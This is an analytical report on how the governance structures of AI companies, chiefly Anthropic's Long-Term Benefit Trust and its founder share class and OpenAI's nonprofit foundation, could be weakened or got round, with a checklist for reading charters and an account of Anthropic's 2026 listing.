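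The CMA concluded that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots. It treated the deal as a merger under competition law, but cleared it because Inflection had been a weak competitor. Inflection survived, and Daily Maverick reported that it was trying to offload computing capacity as it turned from consumers to business customers. A year later its new chief executive told Tech Brew (2025) that he liked the public benefit structure because it let people ask why they should trust the company, and that Inflection would not join the race to build the largest systems.

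This doesn't prove that Inflection betrayed its mission. The company was struggling to attract users, and the staff may have thought they could do more good at Microsoft. But its public benefit status did not keep the staff or the exclusive use of its technology inside the company. The investors received money for giving up their claims, but the public had no claims. ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff* describes a similar deal that Amazon soon made with another AI developer, Adept.

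A guardian cannot stop employees from resigning, but it can have a veto over the licence and the waiver. Without them, a buyer would probably pay much less or not make the deal. The veto clause should cover any sale, licence or other transfer of the company's most capable models, exclusive or not, and count linked deals together. It also needs an exception for ordinary customers, or the guardian would have to approve every sales contract. OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the OpenAI Foundation's approval for any sale of OpenAI Group's material assets. The memorandum does not mention licences, although the detailed documents behind it may.

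In the Inflection deal, the buyer paid a large sum for a licence and hired the founders at the same time, and the investors waived their claims. Outsiders could watch for these features in other deals. A licence fee far above the seller's normal revenue is a reason to ask what else the buyer is getting.

### Enlarging the board or creating new voting stock

The bylaws often set the number of directors, and many boards can change the bylaws by themselves. This is especially risky for a guardian with a fixed number of seats that has left one empty. If it has filled only three of its four seats on a board of seven, the other three directors can use a chief executive's casting vote to add two seats and fill them. Filling the empty seat later would not restore the guardian's majority. A right to a majority of the seats, like the one Anthropic's trust has, prevents this. A listed company must normally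 disclose a change to its bylaws within days, so outsiders can learn of this one soon after it happens, if not before.

Issuing new stock can have a similar effect. Many charters authorize "blank check" preferred stock, which lets the board create new series and decide what rights they carry. Troutman Pepper (2023) describes a company whose charter gave its board this authority. The board adopts a resolution and files it with the state, and the new rights become part of the charter without a stockholder vote. If those rights include electing directors, the guardian may lose its majority before it can object.

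A company could get around the protection by issuing new voting stock, and OpenAI's memorandum guards against this fairly thoroughly. The Foundation must approve any new shares of OpenAI Class N and, with one exception, any new stock that carries a vote on directors. It must also approve any amendment that would give existing stock such a vote. The exception allows OpenAI Group to authorise more Class B stock and to issue it in acquisitions, so anyone relying on the clause needs to know exactly what votes Class B carries. If a company has no such clause, outsiders can watch for a certificate of designations, the public filing that creates a new series of stock.

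### Moving decisions to another body

A guardian may elect most of a board that no longer makes the decisions the guardian cares about. The board can delegate work to committees, and a committee of three might include only one director the guardian elected. The company can also move a project into a subsidiary with its own board, or promise a large investor by contract that it won't act without the investor's consent.

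Some of these moves are easier to undo than others. The full board can normally take power back from a committee, and a parent company can replace the directors of a subsidiary it owns. But if the company moves its research into a joint venture and a partner holds half the votes, the guardian's directors can't recover control without the partner's agreement.

The clause should give the guardian's directors a majority on every important committee, apply the guardian's vetoes to subsidiaries, and require the guardian's consent before major work moves to a company outside the group. At OpenAI, the safety committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract gives the committee an effective right of approval over OpenAI Group's safety and security decisions. The committee's authority also covers "controlled affiliates", which probably excludes a joint venture that OpenAI does not control. Outsiders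 can look for signs of such moves, including new committee charters, unfamiliar names in a listed company's annual list of subsidiaries, and researchers who do the same work for a new employer.

### Capturing the guardian through people

All the routes so far need a transaction or a board decision. Influencing the people who exercise the guardian's powers may be simpler, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Trustees often choose their own successors, as Anthropic says its trustees do. If they ask the company's executives for suggestions, the candidates will tend to be people the executives already like. A trustee who has a one-year term and wants another may also avoid a fight with colleagues who are close to the company. A trust agreement can bar recent employees and investors from serving, and can let an outside body propose candidates. Several appointees in a row with ties to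 the founders would be a reason for concern, as would several trustees leaving soon after a dispute.

Leaving a seat empty, as Anthropic's trust did, weakens a guardian without anyone having to argue for the change. A charter or trust agreement can set a deadline for filling a seat and name someone else to fill it if the deadline passes. Delaware law also lets a charter give some directors more votes than others, so the guardian's remaining directors could cast the missing director's vote until the seat is filled. Any vacancy that lasts more than a few months should be explained.

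If the same people sit on the guardian's board and the company's, as many of OpenAI's directors do, they have to supervise their own decisions. Requiring most of the guardian's members to hold no position at the company would deal with this. OpenAI's memorandum requires only that the chair of the safety committee and, within a year, one other director serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The overlap is easy to check by comparing the two lists of directors.

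Guardians also depend on the company for information. Trustees who first learn about a dangerous model from its launch announcement are too late to replace the directors who approved it. OpenAI's memorandum lets the chair of the safety committee attend all board and committee meetings of OpenAI Group and receive whatever the board regularly receives, along with any other safety information that reaches it. This helps, but it doesn't cover problems that managers never report to the board. A stronger clause would let the guardian question staff directly, inspect documents, and hire its own experts at the company's expense. Outsiders will seldom see information being withheld, but one possible sign is that a guardian comments on major decisions only after the company has announced them.

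Finally, a guardian may have signed a voting agreement that limits how it can vote. In October 2026, loops noticed that Anthropic's charter restricted transfers of the trust's share but made an exception for the trust's "entry into the Voting Agreement". The exception implied that the trust was party to an agreement the public had not seen, and loops guessed that it might oblige the trust to choose directors in certain ways, though such agreements sometimes only record which group fills which seat. A charter can remove the doubt by making any promise about the guardian's votes invalid unless the company publishes it. Without such a rule, a capitalised term that the charter leaves another document to define is a good clue that such an agreement exists.

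### A checklist for any charter

1. Check whether the guardian's class vote covers changes made "by merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise".
2. Check that the guardian can vote on a merger that pays cash for its share.
3. Look for a veto over licences as well as sales, and read the exceptions.
4. Find out who sets the size of the board, and whether the guardian elects a fixed number of directors or a majority.
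5. Search for any power of the board to issue preferred stock "in one or more series", and check whether those series could elect directors.
6. See whether the guardian's rights extend to committees, subsidiaries and joint ventures.
7. Find out who chooses the guardian's members, how many also hold positions at the company, and what happens when a seat is empty.
8. Check what information the guardian receives, and whether it can ask for more.
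9. List every other agreement that the charter mentions and try to obtain it. Treat any that remains secret as a possible way around the guardian.

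## Anthropic's trust before the listing, 2023 to September 2026

For the first three years of Anthropic's trust, outsiders could read the company's charter but not the trust agreement or related contracts. The company has since rewritten the charter for its listing, but the earlier version still shows what outsiders can and cannot learn from a charter alone.

### The 2023 design

Anthropic first planned something like the trust in 2021, when it wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its Series A, an early investment round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. Before then, Anthropic asked lawyers and scholars to look for weaknesses in it and help redesign it. When the Series C round closed, the company amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust could hold. It also added a board seat for the new investors.

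Class T gave the trust the right to elect and remove one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and finally three. Anthropic reasoned that a young company often works best with few people to consult, and that it needs more checks as its effects on society grow. A phased start also left time to fix mistakes. According to a passage of the charter quoted under *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, the last stage would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic's fundraising brought that date forward. Time, which reviewed the incorporation documents in May 2024, reported that the trust would elect two directors from July of that year and three from November, about two and a half years before the deadline.

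The trust could already elect one director in 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the first director the trust chose, Jay Kreps of the data company Confluent, until May 2024.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. After that, the trustees elected their own successors to one-year terms. According to Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, the trustees had to consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. The company could not veto a candidate. The trustees could request any information or resources reasonably needed for the trust's purpose, but Anthropic could refuse in some cases, such as to keep customers' information confidential or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

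Departing trustees sometimes left seats empty for long periods. Two of the original five had left by April 2024, and *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* later criticized the trust for replacing neither. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that he left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The trust then had three members. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee, but a trustee who can move straight to a senior post at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even without owning its stock.

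### Three ways to amend the trust

Morley and colleagues described three routes for changing the trust or its rights in any important way:

1. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
2. The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
3. A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees.

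Anthropic expected to make most changes with the trustees' agreement. The lawyers did not explain why the directors' route would close, but it was probably because the trustees would otherwise have been negotiating with a board they had mostly chosen, and could have enlarged their own powers without asking any stockholders. This route closed in November 2024, judging by the dates in Time.

The failsafe was a stockholder supermajority, and the required majority was to increase over time. Anthropic expected to need fewer revisions to the design as it learned from experience, and it expected the stakes to rise as AI improved. Morley and colleagues likewise wrote that more powerful technology called for firmer commitment. The argument about the stakes is sound if the technology develops as Anthropic expects. The argument about experience is weaker, because the threshold would rise on schedule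 even if the trust had done too little for anyone to learn much from it.

### What the charter's thresholds governed

Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said how large the supermajority was. In June 2024 *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* published a term called the "Transfer Approval Threshold" from a copy of the charter obtained from Delaware. Stockholders could meet the threshold either by reaching a percentage of all the votes or by winning enough support in each of three groups.

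| | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Percentage of all votes** | At least 75% | At least 85% |
| **Or all three of these groups:** | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | More than half | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | More than half | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than half | At least 75% |

The count excluded non-voting preferred stock and any votes that Class T might carry. The higher figures took effect one year after the trust could elect a majority of the board, so only the lower threshold protected the trust during that year.

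Descriptions of the threshold as "75%, rising to 85%" omit another way to meet it, which may have been easier. Suppose there were 100 million votes, of which the founders had 40 million, the Series A holders 10 million, the other preferred holders 30 million and employees 20 million. Before November 2025, just over half of the founders' stock, the Series A and the other preferred stock would have been enough, or about 40 million votes. Under the later rule, the three groups would have needed 57.5 million. Both figures are far below the 75 million or 85 million votes that the percentages alone would require.

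The founders could block the group route, since it always required support from holders of at least half of their stock. They may have been able to block the 85% route too. Weinberg and Pau reported in August 2026 that Dario Amodei owned roughly 2% of the company and that the seven founders had roughly equal stakes, which would total about 14%. Some of the other stock carried no votes, so the founders probably held more than 15% of the votes, enough to block an 85% vote if they all refused.

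According to *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a vote meeting this threshold was one of the approvals needed to amend the charter's section on Class T or its article on amendments. The charter did not present it as a way to dismiss trustees, reverse their choice of directors or rewrite the trust agreement. The post's author thought that if Anthropic had meant this threshold when it described the failsafe, the description was "odd and misleading", and suggested that the description might refer to the trust agreement instead.

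The same charter amendments reportedly also needed the support of at least 75% of the board. This is less certain than the stockholder threshold, because the post quotes that threshold in full but only paraphrases the board requirement, and gives the article's number as IX in one place and XI in another. If the paraphrase is right, an amendment needed four votes on a board of five, so once the trust had elected three directors, at least two of them would have had to agree. They might have agreed against the trustees' wishes, but the trust could have removed them before the vote if it learned of the plan in time.

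### Where the failsafe had to be

The post's author could not reconcile the amendment article with the clause that seemed to protect the holder of Class T for as long as the stock existed. If nobody could weaken Class T without the trust's consent, a stockholder threshold for doing so seemed to serve little purpose.

One explanation is that the threshold applied in addition to the trust's consent, so trustees who wanted to surrender or rewrite their own powers would also have needed the stockholders and the board to agree. This fits the route in which trustees and stockholders act together. It also fits the September 2026 charter, under which, loops found, the company could convert Class T into ordinary stock only with both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. Delaware's default class vote also supports this explanation.

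On this reading, stockholders could not have amended the charter to strip an unwilling trust of its power. The failsafe therefore had to work through another document, so loops placed it in the trust agreement.

This does not quite fit the lawyers' statement that the charter used the same amendment rules as the trust agreement. The lawyers had read all the documents, whereas the outsiders had read one of them and were not company lawyers. Both accounts could be right if the trust agreement obliged the trustees to consent on behalf of Class T whenever stockholders reached the required vote. The charter would then have required the trust's consent, but the trustees could not have refused it. The agreement might equally have let the stockholders replace the trustees. The supermajority the agreement required may have matched the charter's figures, but no outsider could check.

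A commenter on the post raised the related problem that stockholders had no clear way to call a vote against the trust once it elected most of the directors. The board would have had to propose a charter amendment, but a change to the trust agreement might not have needed its proposal, which is another reason to look for the failsafe in that agreement.

### The argument that the trust might be powerless

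Before the charter's terms were widely known, AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety commitments, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the public had no good reason to rely on the trust. Stockholders could change or abolish it by a supermajority of unknown size, and a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough stock to form one. Even without a vote, trustees who knew investors could remove their powers might avoid doing anything investors disliked.

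AI Lab Watch also argued that weak terms were the most likely reason for the secrecy, since publishing a percentage would have done Anthropic very little harm. That inference seems too strong, because private companies seldom publish such agreements and Anthropic may simply have followed habit or its lawyers' advice. But the demand for evidence was reasonable, since Anthropic was using the trust to argue that it could put safety ahead of profit. AI Lab Watch did not claim that the trust should have as much power as possible, and accepted that others might need some power over it.

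In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and took him back within days, and worried investors and clients asked Anthropic whether the same could happen there. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not, according to Time. A spokesperson quoted in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* said that the trust would be unable to remove the chief executive or any other employee, even after it had elected three of the five directors. The spokesperson's statement did not mention that the trust could act indirectly, through the board. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a similar crisis was possible.

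The charter addressed part of AI Lab Watch's case by giving actual numbers and leaving non-voting preferred stock out of the count. Amazon and Google, the two investors that most worried AI Lab Watch, now mainly hold non-voting stock. If they already did in 2024, they could not have reached the threshold. The charter post could not establish from public information who held which votes, but it tentatively concluded that the threshold was "super reasonable". If the trust agreement used the same threshold, outside investors would probably have needed the founders' help to use the failsafe. The trust would then have been fairly safe from investors acting alone, but much less safe from investors and founders acting together.

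The author had also worried that the company and long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust in court. Someone independent of Anthropic told the author that this was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, though the author had not verified this. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trustees had to ensure that Anthropic combined its pursuit of profit with its mission, so investors could perhaps have argued that trustees who ignored profit altogether were breaking the rules. The success of such a claim would have depended on the wording of the unpublished agreement.

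### The trust on the eve of the listing

Anthropic amended its charter again in September 2026. According to loops, the amendment merged the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one without changing their power. loops expected a more important amendment just before the listing. Late in September, CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking stockholders to approve special voting stock for the founders.

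An older limit on the trust's directors had also disappeared from the charter. Earlier versions had required certain decisions, listed in a confidential investors' agreement, to have the support of either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred stockholders. Three trust directors on a board of five are only 60%, so they would have needed one more director's support to make any of those decisions. loops thought that the confidential agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers, so the limit may have survived there.

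One of the trust's seats on what was now a board of seven was empty because Kreps had resigned in May 2026, presumably over a conflict of interest. The other six directors were the trust's three, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and one elected by investors. Amodei could not have used his casting vote to block his own dismissal, because he would have had a conflict of interest. But a 3–3 tie would not have removed him either, so the trust's directors would have needed support from his sister or the investors' director.

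The voting agreement was the other large unknown. loops noticed that the charter defined "Founders" by reference to it, which suggests it was already in force. The 2024 charter had done the same. The definition affected the Transfer Approval Threshold, because one of the three groups was stock held by the founders. Anyone who could change the definition might therefore have been able to change whose votes counted without amending the charter. In 2024 a reader had asked whether the agreement let anyone direct how the trust voted, and two years later the public still had no answer.

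The lack of published documents also made it hard to correct mistakes about the trust. On 22 October 2026, the introduction to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) called the trust opaque and said that it could stop company decisions. The known charter terms gave it no general veto. The trust had no duty to make public filings. loops urged Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement at once, but expected that the listing might soon force it to. Anthropic's registration statement became public on 26 October.

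## Anthropic's trust after the November 2026 listing

When Anthropic's stock began trading on 19 November 2026, the trust kept its right to elect most of the board, and the seven founders gained a majority of the votes on almost every other matter put to stockholders. Public investors cannot change the charter unless the founders agree, so they pose little threat to the trust on their own. The trust depends much more on the founders, who include the chief executive and the president of the company that the trustees oversee.

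The trust's right to elect four of the seven directors predates the listing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) traces it to February 2026, under Anthropic's private-company charter. Citing the final prospectus, Zinner adds that one of the four seats requires additional approval. Without that approval, the trust has only three of the seven directors, so readers of the charter need to know who gives it.

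Accounts of the prospectus are consistent about who elects the directors. They are less useful on how that right could be removed, because the exact votes required are set out in the charter and the trust agreement. The new charter's thresholds for changing the trust's rights remain unconfirmed.

### The five classes of stock

Most stockholder decisions go to a general vote in which only Class A and Class F take part. The other three classes have narrower roles.

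| Class | Who holds it | Economic rights | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other stockholders | Yes | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between all holders |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | No | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | No | The election and removal of four directors |
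| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Yes | Only what the law requires |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, and decides stockholder proposals and most other questions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Class F's percentage of the vote stays the same however much Class A stock Anthropic issues. If the company doubled the number of Class A shares, each one would carry half as much of the vote, and the founders would still have 50.1%.

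Class N stock keeps some very large investors out of the general vote. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google 13.4%, so two companies that own more than a quarter of Anthropic cannot vote against the founders or the trust. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also bought $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the public offering. Several of them supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity under contracts that specify when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay. These contracts could give a supplier influence that its shares do not, though Zinner notes that having such a contract is not evidence that a supplier has used it that way.

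A Class N share normally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake to ordinary investors, the buyers could vote, but they would share the same 49.9% with everyone else.

Class E is the hardest class to interpret. NDTV Profit says its votes cover limited matters, which Popular AI calls "specified protections". According to thezvi, each employee's Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the stock they have pledged to charity. Anthropic may have wanted to give most of the employee vote to people who would keep less of any gain from weakening those protections.

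### How four founders direct Class F

Founder LLC is a limited liability company that votes the Class F share. Its original members were Anthropic's seven founders: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Tom Brown. Each founder who remains a member has one vote, according to Financial Express, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority directs the share. While all seven remain members, any four who agree control 50.1% of the general vote, and the other three cannot cast part of it separately.

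The number of votes needed for a majority falls as founders leave. Six members still need four votes, five or four need three, and three need only two. Founder LLC can keep the share with three members, so two people could eventually direct a majority of the vote at one of the world's most valuable companies. They could do so while owning little of it, since by Lichtenberg's calculation a founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say in how Class F votes.

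If most of the founders cannot agree, Class F votes in the same proportions as Class A. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes support a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes do too, and the proposal gets 60% of the total. In practice, the Class A holders decide the outcome when the founders disagree. A founder who expects those holders to share their view has a reason to hold out instead of compromising.

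The Legal 500 welcomed this rule as a good answer to a question that proxy advisers, which advise large investors on how to vote, were bound to ask. The rule is better than deadlock, but it gives outside investors influence only when the founders are divided, and the founders also vote in the Class A count because they own a good deal of that stock.

### Where the founders need other stockholders

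In any vote where Class F counts, four founders can pass an ordinary proposal even if every other stockholder opposes it. They can also defeat any proposal, because Class A has only 49.9% of the votes. They need support from Class A holders to pass a proposal that requires a supermajority. To reach two-thirds, for example, they need another 16.6 percentage points, or about 33% of the Class A votes.

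| Share of the general vote required | Class A votes the founders need | Votes needed from other Class A holders, if the founders own a fifth of Class A |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | None | None |
| Two-thirds | About 33% | About 16.5% |
| 75% | About 50% | About 37% |
| 85% | About 70% | About 62% |

The founders' fifth of Class A is a rough estimate. Financial Express lists founder shareholdings totaling about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options. The Tech Portal valued the outstanding stock at about $1.1 trillion at the offering price of $83, which implies about 13 billion shares. Subtracting the Class N stock held by Amazon, Google, the other partners and the Public Benefit Fund leaves roughly 8.5 billion Class A shares. The founders' share of the Class A vote will shrink as they give away the 80% of their stock they have pledged, unless the recipients vote with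 them.

Turnout could matter more than opposition. If a rule requires 85% of all outstanding votes and a third of the Class A votes are not cast, the founders cannot reach 85% even if everyone who votes supports them. A clause that counted only votes cast would remove this obstacle.

Accounts of the new structure confirm only the simple majority threshold. The 75% and 85% figures come from Anthropic's earlier charter, and two-thirds is a common requirement at other companies. How these higher thresholds would affect a particular change at Anthropic depends on whether the new charter requires more than a majority and, if so, whether it counts Class F votes. The earlier threshold excluded any votes that Class T might carry, and a new one could likewise exclude Class F. The founders would then have only their Class A stock, which would probably be enough to block a change at 85% but not at 75%.

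### Which votes can change the trust

**Amending Class T's rights.** Under Delaware's default rules, an amendment that weakens the trust's right to elect directors needs a board resolution, a majority of the general vote and the consent of Class T's holder. The founders can supply the majority by themselves, but the trust holds the only Class T share, so they also need its consent. They would have trouble getting the resolution from a board on which the trust has filled its four seats. The new charter may add a supermajority or an employee vote. Unless it makes an exception to the requirement for Class T's consent, the founders cannot weaken or remove the trust's rights without the trustees' agreement.

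**Converting the Class T share.** Under the September 2026 charter, loops found, converting the share required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. The listing charter has different classes, so Anthropic must at least have changed which ones vote on a conversion. The company had no obvious reason to drop the requirement for the trust's consent, but only the new charter can show whether it did.

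**Replacing trustees.** According to Zinner, the trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. A trustee who loses the others' confidence can therefore be gone within a year. The trustees must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee before they make an appointment. The Standard reported that Anthropic put Daniela Amodei on that committee, using an exemption from Nasdaq's usual independence rules. This gives Amodei, one of the founders, time to argue against a candidate, but notice does not let her veto one. The trust agreement determines whether anyone outside the trust can also remove a trustee.

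**Amending or ending the trust.** The 2023 failsafe applied here, and nobody has confirmed that it survived the listing. The trust agreement was unpublished, so in October loops could only presume that it let some large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust.

If the failsafe survived, its formula has probably changed. The threshold in the earlier charter could be met by either a percentage of all the votes or the support of three groups, two of which consisted of preferred stock. Preferred stock usually converts into common stock when a company lists, and all five of Anthropic's classes are common stock, so there are no preferred holders left to give their approval. Anthropic must have chosen new groups, kept only the percentage, or removed the failsafe.

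A percentage threshold would also work differently now. Before the listing, the founders were one group of stockholders among several. If an 85% rule now counts Class F, the founders have more than half of the votes needed to meet it, and nobody can reach 85% without them.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

thezvi drew the conclusion from the October filing that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' help. They could not do so in an election for the trust's four seats, because only Class T votes on those. Nor could they do it by an ordinary charter amendment, which needs the trust's consent under the default rules.

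The claim could still be right if the trust agreement lets the two groups replace the trustees, rewrite the trust or end it. It could also be right if the charter makes Class T's rights lapse when Class F and Class E both vote for that. Either arrangement would be a natural successor to the failsafe, with the founders and employees replacing the old groups of preferred stockholders. Class E's existence makes this more plausible, because Anthropic probably had some important vote in mind when it created a class of stock for employees.

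But a vote on "specified protections" could equally protect the trust. The charter might forbid the company to weaken the trust unless the employees agree, in addition to everyone else whose consent it needs. Class E would then be another obstacle to changing the trust. The right reading depends on whether the trust must still consent after the founders and employees have voted, because they can overrule it only if its consent isn't needed.

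On thezvi's reading, only the employees could stop four founders from dismantling the trust. They would be an imperfect check, because they work for the founders and many will admire them. But weighting their votes by charitable pledges favours employees with less to gain personally from a higher share price, and thousands of staff are harder to persuade in private than a few large investors. This could make the employees a better safeguard than the old preferred stockholders were, unless the most generous few hold most of the Class E votes.

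Anthropic's filings are on EDGAR, the public database of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They include the private-company charter, which Zinner links to, but it is unconfirmed whether they include the trust agreement. In a registration statement's numbered list of exhibits, the charter and bylaws come under 3 and important contracts under 10, where the trust agreement would probably be. A reader who finds the agreement can check which groups can vote to change it, whether Class F counts towards that vote, and whether the trustees can refuse a change once the vote has passed.

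### How the founder share entered the drafts

Anthropic submitted several confidential drafts of its registration statement before publishing one, and all are now on EDGAR. The Legal 500 compared seven drafts and found no founder share in the first. In that draft, the trust elected most of the directors through Class T, and no other holder had special control. A later draft added Class F.

In August, Weinberg and Pau reported that Anthropic was preparing stock with extra votes for its founders, which its leaders had never had. In September the company was asking its stockholders to approve the plan, according to the technology news site The Information. By 28 September, Reuters had seen a draft that included Founder LLC. The version Anthropic published on 26 October included Class F. The charter provided for the Class F share to exist immediately before the offering, so the public never owned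 Anthropic stock without it.

Class T still elects four directors, but the listing changed who elects the other three. Before it, common stockholders elected two of them, and investors who held voting preferred stock elected the third. Now the general vote elects all three, and the founders can choose them because they hold a majority of that vote. Previously, if the trust's directors were one vote short of replacing the chief executive, they could have sought support from the director elected by investors. Now they would have to seek it from a director the founders can choose. An empty trust seat, or a refusal of the extra approval that one seat needs, therefore weakens the trust more than it did before.

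The trust probably had no class vote on the creation of Class F. Delaware courts read the default class vote narrowly, and giving the founders new votes did not change any power the charter gave to Class T. The trust had some influence through the board, which had to approve the amendment. If the trust's three directors had all opposed Class F, the board of six would have been tied, and Dario Amodei's personal interest in the share might have prevented him from breaking the tie. So at least one of the trust's directors probably supported it. They may have thought the mission was safer with the founders than with whoever bought the stock.

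A guardian's right to block changes to its own stock does not let it block new stock for other people. The OpenAI Foundation has the right to approve most new voting stock in OpenAI Group. A similar right would have given Anthropic's trustees a direct vote on Class F.

### What happens when the special shares end

Class F has no expiry date. As Lichtenberg explained, it ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so at least five must leave first. Many companies with founder shares set a time limit instead, such as ten years after the listing. Anthropic's rule lets founders who stay keep control for decades. Class E ends when Class F does, so any power employees have to overrule or protect the trust probably ends then too.

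After that, Anthropic's board divides into three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year for a three-year term. A board of seven would have two groups of two and one of three. Replacing a majority would take two annual elections, because no group has four members. By default, Delaware law also prevents stockholders from removing the directors of such a board early without cause. Many companies once used these staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, but The Standard notes that most large US companies now elect all their directors every year.

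How much the staggered board matters depends on whether the trust still has its share.

| | The trust still holds Class T | Class T has ended |
|---|---|---|
| **Class F still exists** | The trust elects most directors, and the founders decide most other votes | The founders probably elect the whole board |
| **Class F has ended** | The trust elects most directors, and Class A holders decide most other votes | Class A holders elect the board in stages |

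If the trust outlasts the founders' control, it will be stronger than it is now. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic by then, but only after the years that matter most for AI. He describes it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If Class T ends first instead, the founders would control both the board and the general vote.

Anthropic has planned for the loss of Class T. Its stated aim was to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and the public benefit provisions would still bind the directors if the share were lost. This planning suggests that there is at least one way to end or transfer the share, but it doesn't show who can do so.

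The surviving provisions may be less secure than they sound. By default, a board resolution and a majority of the general vote can delete them, though the new charter may set a higher threshold, which readers would need to check. Under the default rule, if Class T had ended while Class F remained, the founders could choose the directors who passed the resolution and then supply the majority themselves, and no other voter could stop them. If both special shares had ended, the decision would belong to the Class A holders and the directors they elected.

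### Anthropic's reasons and the investors' objections

Anthropic's main argument for Class F is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as The Straits Times quoted from the filing. The share is also meant to protect the founders from outside pressure. A listed company gains many new stockholders. Some will want it to release products sooner or spend less on safety, and they can campaign for directors who share their views. As long as most of the founders agree, such a campaign cannot win any of the three seats filled by the general vote.

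The argument is weaker for adding Class F to a company that already had the trust. A merger or charter amendment normally needs the board's approval before stockholders vote on it, so a board with a trust majority could already have stopped most changes that threatened the mission. Class F does add some protection. For instance, Delaware law lets stockholders change the bylaws without the board, but public investors can no longer do that against the founders' wishes. Class F also protects the mission if the trustees neglect their job. But the same votes protect the founders' own positions, and an outsider cannot easily tell which purpose mattered more to them.

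US companies must warn investors about risks, so Anthropic itself set out much of the case against the structure. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the company said the model had no direct precedent among public companies. It warned that the structure could obstruct a merger, a tender offer (an offer to buy stock directly from its holders) or an attempt to remove directors, and that the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders might have different interests from other stockholders. Anthropic also told investors that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term.

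Big investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years, as Lichtenberg noted. They usually argue that the people who bear most of the financial risk should be able to replace managers who perform badly. At Anthropic, the founders keep 50.1% of the votes even if they sell or give away their stock, so their voting power could become almost unrelated to their financial stake.

Outside stockholders sometimes push for more caution rather than more profit. The Straits Times gave the example of Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting stockholders who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. The founders' votes at Anthropic can defeat a proposal for more safety as easily as one for less. This is a serious objection to those votes because it applies even for someone who cares only about the mission.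 Popular AI made the related point that the structure leaves decisions about safety and acceptable uses to the judgment of a small group for years.

Anthropic's governance structure seems to have deterred few investors. The company priced its stock at $83 a share, above the range it had first proposed, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the shares ended their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offering price. They closed at $88.91 the next day. Lichtenberg also cited Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The difference may depend more on which companies can persuade investors to accept unequal votes than on the votes themselves.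 Demand for Anthropic's stock shows that investors would tolerate the structure at the offering price, but they had no chance to buy shares in the company without it.

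## OpenAI's nonprofit control and the attorneys general

OpenAI's guardian, the OpenAI Foundation, is a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise it. Anthropic's trust has no such public supervisors. In 2024 and 2025 the two attorneys general pressed OpenAI to drop a plan to end nonprofit control, and they obtained written commitments about how that control would work. Neither got a veto over later changes. The Foundation's board can agree to give up the Foundation's power, and an attorney general who objects has to persuade a court.

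### Why a charity answers to an attorney general

A charity has no stockholders to sue its directors, and the people it serves are often too numerous to do so. State law therefore lets the attorney general act on their behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice noted in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that the people OpenAI serves are "all of humanity". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people can, benefits everyone.

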